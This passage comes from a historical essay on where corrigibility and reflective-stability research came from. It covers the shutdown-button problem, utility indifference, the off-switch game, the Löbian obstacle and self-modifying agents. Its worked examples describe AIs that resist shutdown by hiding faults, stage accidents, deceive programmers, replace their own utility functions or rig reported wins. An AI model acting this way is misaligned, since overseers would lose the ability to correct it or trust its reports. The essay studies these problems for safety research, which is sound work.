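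So even people who admired Yudkowsky usually took Dewey's 2011 paper as the starting point for value learning, which makes it less likely that someone at Berkeley heard about Yudkowsky's 2001 version in conversation. Dewey's version could have reached Berkeley more easily, perhaps through Bostrom's book, but the Berkeley papers contain no sign that it did.

### Grading the evidence

There is no evidence that Berkeley's mathematics came from Friendly AI. Inverse reinforcement learning is older than *Creating Friendly AI*, and the rest of the mathematics comes from game theory, decision theory and research on planning under uncertainty, which the authors cite in detail. Early Friendly AI texts contained no comparable mathematics.

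I think Russell and his co-authors are much more likely to have rediscovered the mechanism, in which uncertainty about the goal leads a machine to accept correction, than to have taken it from Friendly AI. Russell knew of Yudkowsky's work by 2010, and the 2001 argument is very similar. But no one has produced evidence that he or his co-authors had read that argument, and the textbook's summary of the 2008 chapter doesn't contain it. Research on assistants with unknown goals, together with the known result about the value of information, explains the mechanism's origin at least as well. Without a draft or testimony from Russell or a co-author, though, we can't rule out that the idea came from a forgotten conversation.

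The Berkeley researchers credit Wiener with the general warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose, and Russell had been asking since 1995 what would happen if AI succeeded. Friendly AI may still have helped persuade him that the question was urgent. For the shutdown problem, the Berkeley researchers credit *Corrigibility* with introducing it, which documents a link to MIRI. However, they only compare their own model with the one in that paper, and they motivate their question with Turing, Omohundro and Russell. *Corrigibility* also dates from 2015, and whether it draws on ideas from the Friendly AI writing of 2001 depends on where Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors got the problem.

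## Did corrigibility research continue the early work or begin again?

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI that has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to fix its goals. The Berkeley researchers credited the paper with introducing the shutdown problem. Soares and Fallenstein wrote it with Yudkowsky, their colleague at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Because Yudkowsky was a co-author, any ideas from *Creating Friendly AI* that survived in later research should be easiest to find here.

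### What a corrigible agent has to do

"Corrigibility" (2015) calls an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and sets four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the agent should repair the measure or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems. The last requirement is close to the 2001 rule against disabling the interface that lets programmers make changes.

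Correction in general is hard to describe mathematically, so most of the paper is about one crude form of it, a button that shuts the agent down. In the model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function with five properties:

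1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

The second and third properties pull against each other. Suppose normal work is worth 20 to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By giving up 1 unit of normal work, the agent can hide a fault, which cuts that chance to 10%, or stage an alarming accident, which raises it to 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

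| Reward for shutting down | Value of doing neither | Value of hiding the fault | Value of staging an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 60 | 27.1 | 91.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.9 |

If shutting down earns nothing, the agent hides the fault to stay on, and if it earns 100, the agent stages the accident to get shut down. Soares and colleagues proved that a reward that is too low or too high always has these effects when such actions are available. A reward of 20, the same as the value of normal work, removes both incentives, but only while the reward the agent expects from staying on doesn't change. An agent that won the lottery would then lose more by shutting down.

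### Armstrong's detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) already had a method for keeping the two sides equal. It imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. The explosives don't make the AI behave, because it would try to take control of them or of the person. Armstrong wanted the AI to be indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so that it would have no reason to disarm them.

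In his method, a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off. He then adjusts the utility of every outcome with an explosion so that these outcomes are worth as much on average as the ones without:

new utility = old utility − average with an explosion + average without one

Suppose that, on average, survival is worth 50 to the AI and an explosion is worth 5. The correction subtracts 5 from the value of each outcome with an explosion and adds 50. An explosion outcome that was worth 7, perhaps because a copy of the AI survives elsewhere, is now worth 52, but the average for explosions is now 50, the same as for survival. The AI therefore has no reason to give up even 1 unit of value to disarm the explosives.

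Soares and colleagues adapted this to the shutdown button. If someone presses the button, their agent receives its utility for shutting down plus a compensating term. This term is the utility the agent would expect from normal work if nobody pressed the button, minus the utility it would expect from shutting down if somebody did. The term depends on the agent's first action, so whatever that action is, the agent expects the same utility with or without a press.

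### Why the authors thought the problem was unsolved

The compensation makes the agent careless about what it builds, because it cancels the loss from a shutdown, however large. In one of their examples, an agent writes software for heavy construction machinery. If the software obeys the button, normal work is worth 20 and shutting down is worth 3. The compensation is 17, so the agent gets 20 whether or not the button is pressed. If the software ignores the button, normal work is worth 21, because the software is slightly quicker to write, but a shutdown would be a disaster worth −1,000. The compensation is then 1,021, so the agent gets 21 either way and chooses the software that ignores the button.

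The agent also has an incentive to press its own button when it gets bad news. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so working without a press is worth 10. The compensation raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 with the arm and builds it.

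A commenter had raised almost the same objection in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong's idea. The commenter proposed buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die if it lost, because someone indifferent to death would value dying as much as surviving with the prize. Armstrong replied that his correction applied only to outcomes with the same history up to the quantum measurement, and by then the AI would already have lost the lottery. The commenter agreed. But the objection does hold for the 2015 agent, because that agent can build machines that decide whether anyone presses the button.

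Another commenter noticed that Armstrong's AI would act as if it were certain the explosives would not go off. *Corrigibility* (2015) proves a similar result, that the agent chooses its first action as if it believed nobody would press the button. The paper's main technical ideas therefore developed from Armstrong's report and the discussion of it, and nothing in *Creating Friendly AI* resembles them.

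Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with bad news. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because the compensation that caused the trouble was central to the method. They also could not say how much normal work an agent should give up to keep its successors obedient, or what "shutting down" means for an agent halfway through putting up a building. If it stops at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes apart what it has built, part of the agent must keep running for hours or days. They concluded that nobody had a solution, and that one might require giving up utility maximisation.

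Yudkowsky and Soares were still discouraged ten years later. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, reports that simple definitions of corrigible behaviour run into messy obstacles even in toy models.

### Eight references

*Corrigibility* lists eight references, and *Creating Friendly AI* is not among them. The only one by Yudkowsky is his 2008 Oxford chapter. The paper cites it, along with a 2012 article by Bostrom, for the claim that almost all rational agents have a reason to preserve their preferences and resist attempts to change them. It also cites Omohundro's 2008 paper for the same tendency. The other references are Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Armstrong's companion paper, a report on an experiment in which a circuit evolved into a radio, and two classic works on decision theory.

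Yudkowsky's chapter is one of only three references in Armstrong's 2010 report, which cites it for the point that a threat of destruction would not stop an AI from misbehaving. By the grades set out earlier, the link between the chapter and this statement of the problem is documented, though the 2015 paper credits several works.

The 2001 text had described the same problem in more detail, using the example of an AI that blocks a programmer from removing one of three goals. A rule against citing web documents is unlikely to explain the missing citation, because *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), from the same workshop, cited a LessWrong blog post and a draft on MIRI's website. Yudkowsky may have left out his own text because he had disavowed it, or because the chapter made the point in fewer pages and had a respectable publisher.

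His name is on both texts, so he did not rediscover the idea independently, but this doesn't show that his earlier argument shaped the paper. The paper does not identify who contributed which part, and its main technique came from Armstrong. He may also have brought the old idea to the project as an example of what not to do.

### Would an uncertain AI accept correction?

In 2001 Yudkowsky had relied on uncertainty to make an AI accept correction. Soares and colleagues list uncertainty about the utility function among several "simple proposals" that are "easily seen to be unsatisfactory". They imagine a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction but uncertain about what satisfies them. It would accept information about whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Its makers expected to correct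 it by telling it they were dissatisfied. This fails because their mistake was to choose satisfaction as the goal, and the system is uncertain only about what satisfies people.

Yudkowsky therefore co-wrote a paper that rejected something very like his own earlier solution. The match is not exact, because *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already had an answer to the drug example. It warned against an AI that pursues a fixed description of its goal, and proposed one that treats even its source code as only evidence of what its programmers intended. Such an AI could doubt whether satisfaction was the right goal. In 2015, Yudkowsky and his co-authors wanted something similar, a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but they admitted that they were nowhere near able to formalise it.

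Armstrong's companion paper shows how hard this is. In his "Cake or Death" example, an agent is evenly split on whether baking cakes or killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first. Suppose it can tell that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cakes, bake one and score 1. It decides not to ask, because it will then still give each death half a point, cause three and score 1.5.

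This is only an apparent counterexample to Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that an uncertain AI gains by asking, because Armstrong's agent has no opinion that could be wrong about anything outside itself. An agent that treated the programmer's answer as evidence about an existing fact would be convinced as soon as it could predict the answer, and would bake the cake without asking. Armstrong solved the problem by requiring that nothing the agent does can shift its expected probability that a given set of values is correct, whatever facts it learns. He called a simpler version of this rule "conservation of expected ethics".

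Yudkowsky had already made the same distinction in words when he warned that a number attached to a goal is not a probability just because a programmer calls it one. Armstrong credits Dewey, and a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt, with proposing that agents learn their values. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody had formally addressed the conflict between learning new values and following current ones. This is fair, since Yudkowsky's warning was informal. Armstrong and Yudkowsky wrote a paper together that same year, so they could have discussed the idea, but anyone who worked through Armstrong's calculations would find the same flaw. The evidence supports rating the influence as possible, but no higher.

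### MIRI's own dates

In October 2014, MIRI's announcement *New paper* called corrigibility "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". That claim deserves some scepticism because organisations often describe their work as new, and especially because Yudkowsky had published a version of the problem thirteen years earlier. At least the name was new, since Robert Miles had suggested it that May for an idea that people at MIRI were already discussing.

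The 2025 book is better evidence because its authors had more to gain from an earlier date. They were arguing that the problem is hard, and they could have said that Yudkowsky had been working on it since 2001. But in the book's online material, which *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* partly reproduces, they say they proposed the research goal in 2014. Still, 2014 is when they asked other researchers to work on corrigibility, and Yudkowsky had begun worrying about the problem much earlier.

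Sympathetic outsiders also date the concern about incorrigible AI later than 2001. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers critics who suspected alignment researchers of inventing the concern after the fact. He cites a 2015 wiki entry to show that the argument was almost ten years old. Citing the 2001 text would have more than doubled the argument's age, so he probably didn't think of that text as part of the same argument.

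### What later researchers cite

Researchers at Berkeley soon took up the term. In *Corrigibility in AI systems*, Russell and LaVictoire asked for $200,000 to study corrigibility over two years. They must have written the proposal between March 2015, when Patrick LaVictoire joined MIRI, and summer 2016, when the first results were due. They took their definition from Soares and colleagues. They suggested that an agent might be corrigible if it tried to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility was, because a press of the button would be evidence that the agent had its goal wrong. They planned to test this partly by treating the person and the agent as players in a game.

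That is the central idea of the off-switch game, and it appears in a proposal that Russell wrote with a MIRI researcher before the game was published. There was otherwise no evidence that MIRI influenced the Berkeley argument, but the proposal makes it possible. MIRI's own paper had just dismissed uncertainty as a solution, though, so Russell seems the more likely source of the idea. *Creating Friendly AI* is not among the proposal's seven references.

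Much of the other later work also came from people with ties to the original group. Armstrong co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Orseau in 2016, and his involvement connects it to the 2015 paper regardless of what it cites. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) defined a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. It requires that the system shuts down when told to, that the person gives the order whenever shutting down would be better, and that shutting down at the outset would do no harm on average. Everitt had helped write the 2017 off-switch game analysis that began at a MIRIx workshop.

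Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also builds on the 2015 paper. Holtman later commented that he couldn't entirely blame people for neglecting his paper, because it was full of dense mathematics, and that he had written two more readable follow-ups. If specialists could overlook a paper with "corrigibility" in its title, they were even less likely to find the idea in a 278-page text that did not use the word.

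The most recent of these papers, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, is by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University and was presented at a workshop in January 2026. Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. He proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five of the 2015 criteria in every environment of a certain kind. His own agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. For example, if task scores range from −10 to 10 and waiting for approval has a weight of 100, an agent that acts without approval loses 200 points and gains at most 20 on the task. Nayebi warns that this is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

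In 2001 Yudkowsky objected to a very similar design, an AI whose highest goal was to let its programmers make changes. Nayebi's goals of truthfulness and avoiding irreversible effects might prevent some of the tricks that worried Yudkowsky, such as rewiring a programmer's brain. But Nayebi doesn't mention the objection, which a researcher building on the 2001 text would have had to answer.

| Work | Source for corrigibility or indifference | Oldest source for why an AI would misbehave or resist |
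|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2010 | His own proposal | Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter |
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Armstrong, for indifference | Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro, both 2008 |
| Russell and LaVictoire, 2015 or 2016 | Soares and colleagues | Omohundro, 2008 |
| Nayebi, 2026 | Soares and colleagues; Armstrong's 2010 report | Omohundro, 2008, in a 2018 reprint |

In these four works, the earliest source cited for the idea of corrigibility is from 2010, and the earliest cited for the underlying problem is from 2008, not 2001. The two later works credit Omohundro and don't cite Yudkowsky's chapter. A reader of Nayebi's paper could still find the chapter through the references in the 2015 paper or Armstrong's 2010 report, but neither of those lists the 2001 text.

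### A change of approach

The case for continuation rests on the aims of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. In both 2001 and 2015, Yudkowsky asked how to stop a machine from defending a mistaken goal and refused to rely on restraints. The 2015 paper compares penalties for deception to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained alignment ideas, describes an agent very close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, one that thinks of itself as incomplete and welcomes outside correction of its errors.

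The paper's bibliography and mathematics suggest that corrigibility research began again. Three of the four authors had no part in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the main technique dates from 2010, and MIRI itself called the problem area new. Apart from Yudkowsky's name, nothing in the paper would lead a reader to the 2001 text.

But neither account explains why the paper considers uncertainty about goals and rejects it. The authors may have been thinking of Dewey's value learners rather than the 2001 text. Either way, Yudkowsky had once expected uncertainty to make an AI accept correction, and he had now co-written a paper saying it was unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. He, at least, was changing his approach to a problem he had never dropped, while Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong may have been starting afresh, unless they had read the 2001 text or heard its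 argument from him.

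## Where did research on reflective stability come from?

Corrigibility researchers want to stop an AI with bad goals from refusing to let anyone change them. The reasoning behind that refusal can also be useful, because it leads an AI with good goals to protect them while it rewrites the rest of its code. Researchers who study reflective stability try to work out when anyone could rely on that protection.

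### Why an agent would keep its goals

An agent deciding whether to change its goals has to use the goals it already has. In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests that it burn them instead. The agent can predict that it would burn books if it agreed. Its future self would be pleased, but the agent making the decision still loves books, so it refuses. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the published transcript.

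No clear statement of this argument from before 2001 has been found, though the idea of a machine that improves itself is much older. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) traces that idea to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers proposed self-improvement as a topic for AI research, and to Turing's suggestion of a "child machine" that people could teach. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design ever better machines. But someone can believe all of this without asking what happens to a machine's goals as it improves itself. Yudkowsky addressed that question in 2001 with his example of the AI that blocks a programmer from removing one of its three goals, and he noted an exception. He made the basic argument about six years before Omohundro, whom later researchers usually cite for it.

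### Omohundro's route through economics

Omohundro ran Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build self-improving AI. According to a transcript from Self-Aware Systems (2007), he told an audience in San Francisco in September 2007 that if anything altered such a system's utility function, the system would then behave in ways that were "really bad" from its current perspective. He expected such a system to copy the function and lock the copies away in safe places.

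Omohundro reached this conclusion from economics. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round in circles, using up fuel and time without becoming better off by its own standards. Omohundro called such a flaw a vulnerability. He cited a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

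Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals run into. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving AI could look for its vulnerabilities in advance and remove them all. Whatever its original design, it would end up with a utility function, and the best way to maximise that function would be to ensure that its future self still maximises it.

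Omohundro presented the argument directly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He posted the paper on his website that November, and it appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it, such as protecting its utility function or acquiring resources.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had the narrower purpose of designing one kind of AI, which he wanted to keep revising its goals. He imagined that a later researcher might write *Creating Friendlier AI*, a document with a better design and a completely different philosophy. He thought a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would then redesign itself to follow it. An agent with the fixed utility function that Omohundro described would do so only if the redesign scored well on the old function.

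Yudkowsky and Omohundro both thought restraints would fail. Yudkowsky had rejected sealing off part of an AI's code. Omohundro considered giving a system a kind of revulsion at changing its own code, but argued that it might build another agent to do the work, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify that.

They also both noticed exceptions. Yudkowsky's was an AI that agrees to a change because its makers would otherwise destroy it. Omohundro gave three:

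- **Goals about the stored goal itself.** If an agent wants the utility function in its memory to have the value zero for as long as possible, it should overwrite that function.
- **Storage.** If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent may delete parts it doesn't expect to need.
- **Commitment.** An agent may gain by adopting a desire for revenge and letting others see it.

The most interesting exception involves commitment. Suppose a shop's AI cares only about profit, and chasing a thief who stole $50 of goods costs $500. Thieves know it won't chase them. If the AI rewrites itself to want to punish thieves, and can prove it, they stay away and profits rise. Like Yudkowsky's exception, this one depends on other people reacting to the AI's goals, but the shop's AI changes its goals so that it can make a threat, rather than giving in to one as Yudkowsky's AI does.

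### Did Omohundro take the argument from the Institute?

Omohundro had plenty of contact with the Singularity Institute. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that the San Francisco event was the Institute's Singularity Summit and that about 600 people attended. Yudkowsky also spoke there, and when Omohundro introduced Good's prediction, he said that "Eliezer" had already mentioned it. The Institute interviewed Omohundro for 25 minutes the following month, according to Self-Aware Systems (2009).

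Omohundro could not have got the argument from the summit, since he told the audience he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix. He could still have read *Creating Friendly AI* at any time in the previous six years. But in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he attributed the design he expected AIs to converge on to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In his talks he also named Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and other founders of decision theory. Anyone who applies their theory to an agent that can edit its own utility function will quickly arrive at goal preservation. *Creating Friendly AI* may therefore have influenced Omohundro, but a common source in older decision theory explains the similarity about as well.

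Carl Shulman made a smaller contribution to the argument. Omohundro credited him with the commitment exception and said that comments from people at the 2008 conference, particularly Shulman, had led to several additions to the paper. Shulman was writing for MIRI a year later, and its list of his publications, which starts in 2009, includes a 2010 working paper on Omohundro's drives. The commitment exception is not in the 2001 text.

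### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to think carefully before it changed itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at a Swiss AI laboratory, had already made that kind of caution a formal rule in his 2003 description of a "Gödel machine". In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) explain that the machine can rewrite any part of its source code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will improve its expected future utility.

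The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs while the first one runs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its utility function. When the second program proves that a particular rewrite is worth making now, the machine makes it. The rewrite may replace anything, including the program that searches for proofs.

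Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour, or 1,000 points in all. A rewrite would take an hour, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then raise its earnings to 12 points an hour, for a total of 1,188. The machine has to prove that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search, not just that 1,188 is more than 1,000, because it might find a better rewrite later.

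A Gödel machine judges every change to itself by its present utility function, so it has a form of reflective stability built in. But Schmidhuber wanted to build the best possible problem solver for whatever utility function someone supplied. He started from Gödel's 1931 work, in which a mathematical formula refers to itself. There is no evidence that the Friendly AI texts influenced his problem or his mathematics.

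Recent researchers on self-improving programs also trace their work to Schmidhuber. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a system that modifies its own code, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and Darwin's theory. They dropped the requirement to prove that each change is useful, because this is almost always impossible in practice, and instead tested each new version on programming tasks. A good test score is much weaker grounds for trust than a proof, particularly if the new version's goals could differ in ways the test doesn't measure.

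### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent that insists on proofs has a problem when its successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve of building another agent much like itself, which would approve of building another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

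Imagine a factory robot that makes a move only if it can prove that the move is safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The robot can't check all the successor's moves in advance, since the point of building it is that it will find moves the robot would not think of. The robot therefore looks for a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe:

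1. The successor will make a move only if it has proved that the move is safe.
2. So if the successor makes a move, the axioms prove that the move is safe.
3. If the axioms prove that a move is safe, then it is safe.
4. So every move the successor makes will be safe.

The robot can't prove the third step in general. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if these axioms prove S, then S is true", the axioms already prove S. The robot can therefore prove the third step only for moves that it could have proved safe directly. If it could prove the step for every possible move, its axioms would prove that every move was safe, including the dangerous ones.

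Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's more famous result that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the axioms prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true". Now add the assumption that S is false. The enlarged set proves that the original axioms do not prove S. This is equivalent to proving that "S is false" doesn't contradict the original axioms, so the enlarged set has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that S is false therefore contradicts the original axioms, which means they prove S.

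The obstacle applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the robot. A human engineer would see no reason to distrust the copy, but the robot can't approve it by this reasoning.

The robot could build a successor that uses weaker axioms. Suppose system 1 consists of system 0 plus the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, and systems 2 to 5 follow the same pattern. A robot that uses system 5 can approve a successor that uses system 4, which can approve one that uses system 3, and so on. The fifth successor uses system 0 and can't approve another. Each successor also reasons with weaker mathematics than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving AI is supposed to do.

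Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods could avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. MIRI researchers kept looking for ways around the obstacle. In 2013, for example, Benja Fallenstein wrote a report on an infinitely descending sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, so there can always be another successor.

Making trust too easy causes a different problem, the "procrastination paradox", which Yudkowsky described the same year. An agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job until then. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

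The 2001 text contains none of this mathematics. In it, Yudkowsky relied on statistical judgement and a record of the AI's thoughts. He did mention, early on, software that is "definitely known by the system designers to be perfectly reliable", but as one feature of an imaginary perfect program that would also fit into 4 kilobytes of memory and have a telepathic user interface.

*Tiling Agents* starts from the idea that an agent can pursue its goal by building another agent that shares it, and cites Omohundro for this. The paper's logic comes from Gödel and Löb. Yudkowsky worked on both *Tiling Agents* and the 2001 text, so the paper can't have independently rediscovered the general question of when an AI should trust its successor, and he was probably continuing his earlier thinking. But Schmidhuber's machine, described ten years before *Tiling Agents*, accepted a rewrite only with a proof,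 a requirement missing from the 2001 text.

### Self-modification in the circle around Hutter

Another group came to study self-modification through Marcus Hutter's AIXI. In this model, the agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards, but it is not part of that environment, so its actions cannot damage its computer or alter its program. This separation makes theorems easier to prove, but a real robot could run into a rock and break its own processor.

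Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began to remove this assumption in two papers for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* studied agents modelled on AIXI that could change their own code. One test was the "simpleton gambit", in which the environment offers an agent a large reward for turning itself into a simpleton. An agent that cares only about reward has every reason to accept, even though it will never act intelligently again. The other paper let the agent tamper with its own observations. A third paper, in 2012, let the environment rewrite the agent.

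In 2012, Hibbard proved a version of the goal-preservation argument for an agent that can change how it chooses its actions. He showed that such an agent always has an optimal strategy that leaves it unmodified. Hibbard may have got the problem from Yudkowsky when they argued on the SL4 list ten years earlier, but he could also have got it from Orseau and Ring, who had published on it more recently and in a similar mathematical form.

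Everitt, Hutter and colleagues at the Australian National University proved a stronger result in 2016. In their model, every action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of its program or utility function for the next step. In their example, an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

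Whether the AI uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of doing so. Suppose it scores 0.5 per move on average if it keeps playing well, and 0.1 if it stops caring about chess. It counts each later move as worth 90% of the one before, so a steady score of 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total. (The scores and the 90% are invented.)

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | How it expects to play after the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
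|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | As well as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | Badly | 5 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent makes the change because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. It may then care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise that a new goal would affect its play. It might therefore damage itself by accident. A realistic agent refuses to make the change.

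"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proved that if a realistic agent starts with a best strategy, any later version of itself that it chooses will also act optimally under the original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that at least one best strategy leaves the agent unmodified. Nobody knows which best strategy an agent will choose, so safety depends on all of them being harmless. An agent can still make useful changes to itself, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

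Goal preservation therefore depends on how programmers build the agent. Omohundro mentioned part of this in his 2008 talk, where he assumed that the system could to some extent model the future effects of its actions. Everitt and colleagues add that it must also judge those effects by its present utility function. They warn that an agent designed to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, would have an incentive to modify itself, and they point out that many general AI systems are built around this method.

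Their result assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions would modify it and what the modifications would do. The result also doesn't rule out a realistic chess agent leaving its goal alone and tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win every time. They admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by the original utility function, since they defined them that way. It was harder to prove that no best strategy leads to a harmful change.

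A realistic agent also resists its designers if they made a mistake in its original utility function, a problem for which Everitt and colleagues cite *Corrigibility*. They add that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value will want to modify itself to stop learning, and they cite Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics would have been relevant here because it lets an AI learn without changing its real goal, but they do not mention it. They cite Dewey's 2011 paper for value learning.

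### What the 2016 paper cites

Their bibliography has 25 entries, eight of which Hutter wrote or co-wrote. It includes Omohundro's 2008 paper, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hibbard's 2012 article and three papers by Orseau and Ring. Three other entries, one by Dewey, one by Soares, and one by Soares and his co-authors, are on MIRI's publication list. The bibliography does not include *Creating Friendly AI* or *Tiling Agents*.

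Everitt and colleagues credit Omohundro with the argument for goal preservation, which they set out to formalise, and they say that their work grew out of a MIRIx workshop. MIRI therefore had a documented role in the paper's origin. The early Friendly AI texts could have influenced the paper only indirectly, for instance through Omohundro or Hibbard, and it is no more than possible that they influenced either writer.

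The grades below are for the influence of the Friendly AI texts of 2001 to 2008, not that of MIRI's later research.

| Work | Influence on the problem | Influence on the mathematics | Main source of the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, 2003 | No evidence | No evidence | Gödel |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Possible | No evidence | Von Neumann and later decision theorists |
| Orseau and Ring, 2011 | No evidence | No evidence | Hutter |
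| Hibbard, 2012 | Possible | No evidence | Hutter; Orseau and Ring |
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013 | Probable | No evidence | Gödel and Löb |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2016 | Possible, through Omohundro or Hibbard | No evidence | Hutter; Orseau and Ring |

Some ideas also passed from Hutter's circle to the Institute. The Institute's publication list includes a 2009 paper by Peter de Blanc on "universal artificial intelligence", Hutter's name for his theory, and a 2015 paper on variants of AIXI. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares published *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which deals with the Löbian obstacle. Its title ends with the title of Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a phrase unusual enough to identify that paper as a source.

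## Did the ideas travel through people, books and money instead of citations?

Researchers who never read *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) could still have come across its ideas before publishing their own work, either in a book or through a colleague who knew the text.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom was well placed to pass on Yudkowsky's ideas. He had edited the Oxford volume that included Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and MIRI lists a 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI that the two co-wrote. Bostrom also published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and thanked Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements.

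In the book, Bostrom imagines writing some values on a sheet of paper, sealing it in an envelope, and giving an AI the goal of realising whatever values the paper describes. The AI can't read the paper, but it can form hypotheses about its contents and look for evidence. As the AI learns, its beliefs about the goal change, but the goal stays the same.

Yudkowsky had treated supergoals in this way in 2001, and Bostrom named external reference semantics and causal validity semantics as Yudkowsky's proposals. For a mathematical version, Bostrom used Dewey's value learners. In the next chapter he quoted Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition and compared it with alternatives, such as telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom is therefore documented for both ideas, by the grades set out earlier.

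*Superintelligence* described Yudkowsky's 2001 idea two years before Russell's Berkeley group published a similar one. Russell praised the book in an endorsement that its publisher used, and his group cited it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016.

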